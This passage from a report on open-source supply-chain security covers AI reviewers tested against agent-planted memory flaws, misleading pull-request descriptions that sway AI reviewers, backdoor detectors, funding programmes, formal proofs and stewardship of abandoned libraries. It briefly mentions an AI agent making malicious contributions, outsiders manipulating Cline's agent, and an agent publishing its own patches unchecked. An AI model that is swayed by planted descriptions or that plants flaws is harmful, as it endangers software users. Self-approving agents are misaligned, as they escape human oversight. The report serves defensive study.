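Researchers can test AI reviewers on private copies of a project, which takes up no volunteer's time and allows much larger samples. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, in which AI agents planted memory errors in copies of 14 C and C++ libraries, including curl and XZ. A flaw counted only if the attacking agent also supplied an input that crashed the altered code but not the original, and 1,088 flaws qualified. Three AI reviewers examined the altered code for each flaw without seeing the input and repaired whatever they found. The researchers then ran the input again to see whether the code still crashed.

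Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. Only 28 flaws, or 2.6%, got past all three. Sonnet 5's miss rate ranged from 2% in the easiest of three settings to 24% in the hardest. The most successful attacker was a model that anyone can download, though its lead was clear only against Sonnet 5. Such attacks would therefore still be possible even if the companies' own models refused to help.

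GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, compared with 91% of all flaws, so the two models tend to miss some of the same ones. Adding GPT-6-Sol to Sonnet 5 would still have reduced the misses from about 14% to between 4% and 5%. When the Claude models missed a flaw, they usually approved the code. When GPT-6-Sol missed one, it usually objected to the submission but repaired the wrong part. A maintainer who merged that repaired version would have let the flaw in, but rejecting the whole submission would have kept it out.

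These detection rates are good, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, and a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will also catch most attacks. The instructions also told the reviewers to look for memory errors that an attacker could exploit, a hint that a maintainer's AI reviewer might not have.

### Reassuring descriptions

A pull request includes its author's description of the change, and an attacker can write anything there. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested whether misleading descriptions sway AI reviewers. They took 150 real security fixes, reversed each one to restore the old vulnerability, and paired each reversed fix with 15 kinds of misleading description. To save money and make the test harder, they kept only the 1,062 combinations that had fooled at least one of two cheap models.

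The eight reviewers differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of the changes whatever the description said, while several weaker models rejected fewer than 35% under the most effective kinds of description. GLM-5 fell between these groups. It seems to have been able to recognize the planted code but was swayed by the description. When changes it had approved under its worst kind of description came with a different one, it rejected more than 80% of them.

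Opus 4.7 also called submissions deliberate deceptions more often than the other models did, in about a quarter of its reviews. No other model did so in more than 10%. However, Melo and colleagues tested no harmless changes, so their results don't show how often Opus 4.7 would accuse an honest contributor. All the vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have seen the original fixes in training and might do worse on new flaws. Newer models may do better. Either way, a maintainer can safely treat a submission's description as unverified and have the reviewer check each claim in it against the code.

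### Detectors with measured false alarms

Lily, built by Kokkonis and colleagues, is one of the few detectors with published rates for both misses and false alarms. It does not use a language model. It fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and raises an alarm if the program does something that is both new and unusual for it. In tests on 13 commits containing backdoors and 432 harmless ones, Lily caught the backdoors 90% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless commits. On complete releases, which bundle many changes together, it caught 83% and wrongly flagged 4.3%.

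The researchers think Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks between 2010 and 2021. But Lily needs a fuzzing harness, which many small libraries lack. It also looks only for hidden access, not for flaws that resemble honest mistakes.

Backdoors are harder to detect when a reviewer has only the compiled program and not its source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, introduced a test of this with the help of a reverse-engineering specialist. According to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best models found 49% of the backdoors. One of these, from Google, also reported a backdoor in 17% of the clean programs, while an OpenAI model found 46% and raised no false alarms. The test has only 33 tasks and includes no model newer than spring 2026.

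*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to the XZ backdoor. GPT-5 compared the compiled library before and after the attack and correctly classified the new version as malicious. A smaller version of GPT-5 classified it as harmless when given only its own summaries. This is one case examined in hindsight, and the attack was so famous that the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

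### Scanning package registries

Reviewing pull requests doesn't stop an attacker who publishes straight to a registry, so security companies also scan the packages themselves. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on files from 10 malicious and 93 harmless PyPI packages, with various instructions and settings. The models missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the set-ups, but most of the alarms were false in 51% of the set-ups.

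GPT-4.1, the only commercial model in the test, had an almost perfect score. One open model's score ranged from zero to perfect, depending on its settings. With only ten malicious files, each miss lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

Ryan and colleagues' sample had about nine harmless files for each malicious one, but they estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. A scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would raise about one false alarm per malicious file in the sample, but about seven per malicious package on PyPI.

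False alarms can be reduced with enough work. Datadog has a language model check nearly 10,000 changes to its own code each week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that early versions wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Six months of adjusting the instructions and collecting examples reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week. The system caught every change in its test set that came from a known npm attack. The set also included simulated attacks, and the published accuracy figures imply that the system caught at least 87% of all the malicious changes.

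This is a company's report on a product it sells, and few libraries have a security team that could spend six months on such tuning. But the system has had some success outside the test set. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes how the system caught malicious contributions by an AI agent to Datadog's open-source projects. Datadog has since extended the method to whole packages and registries.

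Registries now remove the best-known malicious releases within hours, as npm did with those of chalk, debug and axios, whereas the event-stream attack of 2018 lasted 52 days. Chalk, debug and axios are among the most closely watched packages in the world, so a malicious release of an obscure package may well stay up longer. A few hours can also be enough to affect many users. Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate that a malicious release of litellm, a popular Python package, affected 40,000 downloads in March 2026.

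### Why most alarms are false

Planted code, like impostor maintainers, is so rare that even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 of 10,000 changes are malicious, and a reviewer catches 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 malicious changes and about 200 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real, even though it judges about 98% of all changes correctly.

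The table keeps the 90% detection rate and varies only the false-alarm rate. The second row uses Lily's rate for commits and the third uses Datadog's.

| Innocent changes wrongly flagged | False alarms | Malicious changes caught, on average | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 1.8 | 38% |

Catching every malicious change instead of 90% of them would add only 0.2 real alarms, which would barely affect the last column. The false-alarm rate matters most when attacks are rare, but the two largest tests of AI reviewers don't include it.

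For a lone maintainer, the rarity of real alarms may be a bigger problem than the number of false ones. If the owner of the subtitle library receives 200 changes a year, a 2% false-alarm rate means four false alarms a year, and checking them might take a day or two. At the same rates, the reviewer would catch a malicious change only once in about 28 years, after some 110 false alarms. Long before then, the maintainer would have learned to assume that every alarm is false, and might dismiss the real one as quickly as the others.

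The maintainer could instead decline every flagged change unread. That would reject about four good contributions a year, some of them from newcomers the library needs, and still let through one malicious change in ten. A registry or a large company is better placed because it handles 10,000 changes often enough to justify paying people to investigate flagged changes and adjust the reviewer.

### Crude malware and plausible mistakes

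The evidence suggests that defenders have the advantage against crude malware, such as code that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger. Few honest libraries do anything like that, so a reviewer can flag it without flagging much harmless code. In *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026), a programmer describes asking an AI agent to read a project that a supposed recruiter had sent him. The agent, which could only read files, found the backdoor in seconds. He was already suspicious, though, and the project stayed online after he reported it to GitHub. Finding crude malware is now easier than getting someone to look for it before users install it.

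There is much less evidence about subtle planted flaws that look like honest mistakes. Wu and Lu tested people on three such patches. Yang and colleagues used more than a thousand flaws, but AI agents wrote them, and an experienced human attacker who had studied one library for a year might hide flaws better or worse. Nobody has published an AI reviewer's false-alarm rate on such flaws. That rate would also be hard to define, because a reviewer may find a real bug but wrongly conclude that it was planted.

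That ambiguity partly helps defenders. If the subtitle library's missing length check were deliberate, tools that find accidental flaws could still find it, and the same fix would work. But a maintainer who thought the omission was a mistake would thank the contributor for the report and keep accepting their patches.

A successful attack of this kind might therefore never be recorded as an attack. Someone would report the flaw, the maintainer would fix it, and the CVE would describe an ordinary bug. Few people search for planted code in libraries already in use. *ROSA* (2025), which presents a tool for finding backdoors, notes that such audits are so difficult that they often don't happen. So the absence of known cases does not show that there are none. If one in every thousand vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed in 2026 had been planted, the public record could look the same.

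## 2025 and 2026: money, tools and rules to get flaws fixed

Somebody with the right to change a library has to remove its flaws, whether an attacker planted them or a contributor introduced them by mistake. By 2026 these people were receiving far more reports than before. The OpenSSL team's security inbox, for example, used to get about nine messages a month and now gets about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Companies, foundations and the EU have responded with grants, engineers, mathematical proofs and legal duties. Most of this help requires a maintainer who can apply for it or at least answer an email, and some libraries don't have one.

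### Grants and hired reviewers

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to help maintainers triage and fix the large number of reported flaws. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, manage the money. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls such commitments a genuine start, but predicts that efforts that only find flaws will fail if they ignore whether projects can respond.

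Bressers's count implies that npm, one of several package registries, has about 6,500 heavily used packages with a single maintainer. Divided equally among those packages alone, $12.5 million would come to about $1,900 each, slightly less than OpenSSL's foundation received in donations in the year before Heartbleed.

Alpha-Omega also pays organisations that can work on many libraries. It sponsors Ruby Central, the non-profit behind RubyGems, though Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Ruby’s defenses with AI* doesn't give the sum. Ruby Central is hiring a small team of security engineers to search important packages with AI and check every finding before contacting a maintainer. Ruby Central sent its first report on 23 April 2026, about a flaw in Nokogiri, a library that reads XML and web pages. The flaw let a short piece of malformed text keep a program busy indefinitely. The maintainers accepted the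 report, fixed the flaw and published an advisory.

RubyGems hosts about 190,000 packages. Five engineers each reviewing one a week would need more than 700 years to finish. Ruby Central therefore starts with the packages ranked highest by OpenSSF's Criticality Score. But that score counts contributors and recent activity as well as dependents, so a rarely updated library with one maintainer can rank low even if thousands of programs use it.

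GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects money and security training. GitHub launched it in late 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each. *Securing the supply chain at scale* (GitHub, 2025) covers the first 71 projects, including Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama's developers examined how an attacker might use each part of the system, from the build process to the automatic updater, and removed unneeded dependencies.

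GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that by February 2026, after another 67 projects had taken part, participants had issued 191 CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords and tokens. The number of secrets dealt with is the more useful sign of progress, because a thief could have used some of them to publish a harmful release. Projects might have disclosed many of the flaws covered by the CVEs without the fund.

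The fund's third group included Node.js, LLVM and the main version of Python, all of which have large teams. A lone maintainer would probably gain more from $10,000. At ACM Queue's old rate of about $100 an hour, it would pay for 100 hours of work, or 20 weeks for someone who spends five hours a week on a library. But a maintainer with a full-time job can't always find more time for the library, even if paid.

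Far more money goes to software that companies already pay for. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May 2026 with $5 billion, 400 times the amount of the March grants. It is meant to fix the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run. The subtitle library would benefit only if one of those customers used it, and its other users would benefit only if Red Hat also sent the fix back to the original project.

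### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits lend engineers to open-source projects through a programme called Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits' staff use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check the results, and write patches and tests with the maintainers. In the programme's first week, in June 2026, they opened 64 pull requests and 51 issues (public reports) across 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go language. By 22 June, Trail of Bits (2026) listed 37 of the pull requests as merged and 19 of the issues as closed with a fix.

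These counts leave out flaws that the engineers reported privately. They also include many changes that did not fix a vulnerability, such as new tests, fuzzing harnesses and automatic checks on build systems. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a model that set up fuzzing for a heavily reviewed C library in less than a day. The company thinks this would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. A small library could benefit even more if somebody maintained the harnesses after the engineers left.

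The speed of the fixes still depended on the maintainers. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving private reports. A lone maintainer with a day job could rarely work that fast.

A later tally by Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 have a fix awaiting a decision. The tally lists no fix yet for the other 1,357 (two-thirds), though some never needed one because maintainers closed the reports during triage. Dozens of the listed bugs concern scapy, a tool for building and reading network messages. Many of these involve different malformed messages that all stop scapy from recording traffic, so one change might fix several.

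In a far more urgent case, the security company Calif, working as part of Patch the Planet, used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use. Another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October, PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the disclosure. The effort took about two months. Since two companies found the same flaw separately, an attacker might have found it during that time too.

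Maintainers have to apply to the programme, and Trail of Bits gives those it selects a week of an engineer's time. A library with one maintainer can take part if that person hears about the programme and persuades Trail of Bits that the library matters, but an abandoned library has nobody to apply for it.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft tested another way to reduce maintainers' work in a pilot named after MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws. They announced the results in November 2026. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps:

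1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched the code and produced thousands of raw findings.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked that the remaining flaws were real and worked out how to fix them.
4. They sent the maintainers 99 private reports with suggested fixes.

Manual checking took an average of about two days per project. The six projects were the AI agent AutoGPT, the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, the AI toolkit FastMCP, the image processor ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the 99 reports would take the six projects 50 to 100 hours, while even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

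By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. The other 41 fixes may already have been visible to attackers in public code.

A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. At curl, however, Stenberg says that fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem, and that the assessment takes longer. The two projects may be at different steps of the same process. Curl mostly receives reports that its own team has to check, while Microsoft's researchers had already done most of that work for Netty. CNCF predicted in April that the bottleneck would move in this way.

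Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 reports, 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. The table compares both efforts with Patch the Planet and with Anthropic's scans of open-source code.

| Programme | Reported flaws | Fixed | Share fixed | Reports per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% | 16.5 |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% | 59 |
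| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% | 29 |
| Anthropic's scans, to November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 7.5 |

Anthropic sent the fewest reports per project but had the lowest share of them fixed, so the number of reports per project can't be the main reason for the differences. Checking and suggested fixes probably helped, since many of Anthropic's reports went out unchecked. But the choice of projects also matters. All six projects in the MDASH pilot had already received support from GitHub's fund, and their software has more than 20 billion downloads a month. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, some of which may hardly be active. To isolate the effect of checked reports, GitHub would have to take a group of similar small libraries, send checked reports to half of them at random, and send raw findings to the rest.

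None of these figures shows how many users have installed the fixes. JPMorganChase wants to use that number to measure the success of Akrites, an industry effort it helped start in June 2026 to coordinate work on flaws found by AI.

### What a machine-checked proof rules out

Testing and review can miss a flaw, but a mathematical proof can show that a particular kind of failure is impossible. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before it could complete a proof. This kind of work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

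Such a proof starts from a precise description of what the code does and derives the property from it in small logical steps. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step. Users therefore have to trust the checker rather than Claude's reasoning, but someone still has to make sure that the statement Claude proved is the one that matters.

Suppose Claude proves that the subtitle library never reads memory outside a file's own data, for any file of up to 1,000 bytes. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of exactly that length, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A fuzzer that tries 10,000 files a second would test about 300 billion in a year. The proof covers every file up to that length, including the one with a false length that fuzzing might never produce.

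But such a statement has limits. One of Anthropic's examples concerns a library for RISC-V, a design for computer chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several parts of the library at once, or functions that the test programs never call. In the subtitle library, a proof about single-line entries would leave the function for multi-line entries unprotected, just as an incomplete patch would.

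A library can also be free of memory errors and still do the wrong thing. It might reject harmless files, skip a permission check or let in anyone who knows a secret password. A proof can rule these out only if somebody states the correct behaviour precisely enough to prove it. A proof about the public source code also doesn't protect users if someone publishes a different package with a stolen token. Users could guard against this only by checking that the package they install matches the code covered by the proof.

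Every change to the covered code can invalidate a proof, so a maintainer who accepts patches needs a way to update it. A model might do this cheaply, but a maintainer who can't read proofs would depend on the model or a specialist to explain why a legitimate patch had failed. Abandoned libraries are unusually good candidates in this respect, because their code doesn't change and a proof can stay valid for years without maintenance. If Claude finds a bug while attempting the proof, however, somebody must still publish the repaired version.

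### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers, the companies that sell products containing software, legally responsible for the security of those products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties also apply to products that were already on sale.

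Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to choose the libraries they build on with care, keep a list of each product's components, and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source library in its product must tell the library's maintainer, remove the danger from its own product, and share any fix it has written with the maintainer. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

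The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but do not sell it as manufacturers. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. Stewards don't face fines, and the article on them applies from December 2027.

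The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for, or on hobbyists who publish a library without any commercial activity. Accepting donations doesn't by itself make a project commercial, but a maintainer who sells a library or profits from supporting it may count as a manufacturer. The Act would exempt the owner of the subtitle library but cover the company that sells the video player.

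The duties already in force apply only when a flaw has been attacked. VulnCheck found very few attacks on the flaws that Anthropic reported, so these duties will affect few of the flaws that AI tools find. The rules for 2027 could make a larger difference for small libraries. The video player's developers can now fix the missing length check in their own copy without telling anyone, but from December 2027 they will have to send the fix to the maintainer.

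But the Act doesn't require companies to pay the maintainer or to ensure that the maintainer can use what they send. If 200 companies ship the subtitle library, its maintainer could receive 200 reports and several conflicting patches. If the library has no maintainer, a company can still satisfy the Act by repairing its own product, leaving the flaw in everyone else's copy. It could also replace the library or pay somebody to look after it. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to do one of these things, but it is too early to know which they will choose.

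### Who can fix an abandoned library

A good patch for an abandoned library can wait indefinitely because nobody with permission to merge it is reading. IT Brew's *An ‘EmeritOSS’ effort maintains archived open-source projects* (2026) describes the concern in November 2025, when the developers of Ingress NGINX, a popular component for Kubernetes, announced that they would stop maintaining it. A month later libxml2, which reads XML for many other programs, briefly lost its only maintainer when Nick Wellnhofer stepped down as planned (Posch, *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained*, 2025). Both cases were public and involved well-known software, but the owner of a more obscure library might stop answering without an announcement.

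Even a library with several contributors can be unable to release a fix if one person can merge patches but another, who has disappeared, holds the publishing account. Robertson (2026), in *Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?*, suggests that projects test in advance who could ship a release or recover a project account. The test takes little effort and is much easier to pass while the maintainer is still around.

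If nobody has access, anyone can still publish a repaired copy under a new name, but existing programs will keep downloading the old package until their developers switch.

A registry can reach all those users at once by giving the package's existing name to a new maintainer. PyPI may do this if its staff can't reach the owner, nobody has released a version for a year, and the applicant has already improved their own copy. But this gives a stranger the same power that right9ctrl gained over event-stream, and an attacker could easily make the required improvements with a coding agent.

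### Paid stewards

Paid organisations have begun to offer an alternative to trusting a stranger. Chainguard, a company that sells secured open-source software, runs EmeritOSS, a programme that takes on selected mature projects whose maintainers have left. The programme makes a public copy of each project, updates its dependencies and publishes new releases, according to BetaNews' *Chainguard aims to improve stewardship of mature open source projects*.

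The founders of Akrites include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks, and Alpha-Omega provided the first money. The Linux Foundation (2026) promises that Akrites will coordinate reports of flaws and send fixes to maintainers "on maintainers' terms". If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version itself.

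Each Akrites member lends one to ten engineers, so the 20 or so founding members would supply 20 to 200. By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, expected it to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites has not published a count of fixes.

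Some open-source developers worry that such a body could overrule them. On a security mailing list, Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard Akrites would publish its own version of a project that did not fix flaws "fast enough". In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Wheeler (2026) replied by quoting the announcement, which limits this to packages without an active maintainer.

That answers the objection for Akrites as announced, but Chainguard, one of its founding members, has proposed going further. In *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, it proposes that the steward also step in when a maintainer is reachable but can't fix a flaw in time. Chainguard hasn't settled whether "in time" should mean a week or a month. The difference could determine whether a stranger starts publishing a rival version of a library while its lone maintainer is on holiday. But users of a library with a serious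 flaw can't wait for every maintainer who promises to look at it soon.

Chainguard plans to run such a service itself and later hand it to a neutral organisation. The service would copy each package into one official place, publish signed builds and receive future reports about it. It would repair only the latest version and set an end date for its support. If the old maintainer returned, it would hand the work back after a review.

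Chainguard guesses that five engineers would cost $2 million to $4 million a year. They could publish 1,000 to 2,000 fixes a year, at roughly $1,000 to $4,000 each, if most reports came with a usable patch, but only a few hundred if they had to write the fixes themselves. Maintainers had not answered 1,452 of Anthropic's reports by November. Five people would need about a year to clear that many by the optimistic estimate and several years by the pessimistic one, and they would also be receiving reports from everyone else.

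### Agents as caretakers and the risk of a new takeover

Chainguard's optimistic estimate assumes that software builds and publishes each fix, and that people spend only about two hours judging it. A coding agent could also write the patch, test it and prepare similar fixes for older versions. But if the agent approved and published its own patches, nobody would be there to notice a mistake. In Team Atlanta's test, about a fifth of the best agents' passing patches were wrong. A wrong patch in an abandoned library might stay there for years, because no maintainer would know enough to question it. Outsiders could also manipulate such an agent, as they did Cline's.

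Human stewards create a similar danger on a larger scale. Chainguard compares a trusted channel for many packages to a "skeleton key", and says that a breach of it would be worse than never having built it. An attacker who steals the account of the subtitle library's owner puts the users of one library at risk, but one who gets into the build system of a steward with 2,000 libraries endangers the users of them all. The steward can afford much stronger protection than a volunteer, including physical security keys and several approvers for each release. It also has many users who would notice a problem, but attackers have more reason to target it.

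An impostor who controls an absent maintainer's old email address could also claim to be that person and ask the steward to return the library. Chainguard writes that nobody wants to hand the keys back to Jia Tan, and suggests a written procedure and a review period. The review should establish the person's identity as well as the quality of their patches, and the steward could keep a second approver in place after the return.

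These risks are smaller if the steward has little power over each library. An agent could prepare the fix without publishing credentials, two people from different organisations could approve it, and a public record could show every change since the original maintainer's last version. The steward could publish under a new name and leave the old package untouched, so users could choose whether to trust the new one. But fewer users would then get the fix. The streaming company, where hardly anyone knows that the subtitle library is on its servers, would probably never hear of the new version or of when support for it ended.
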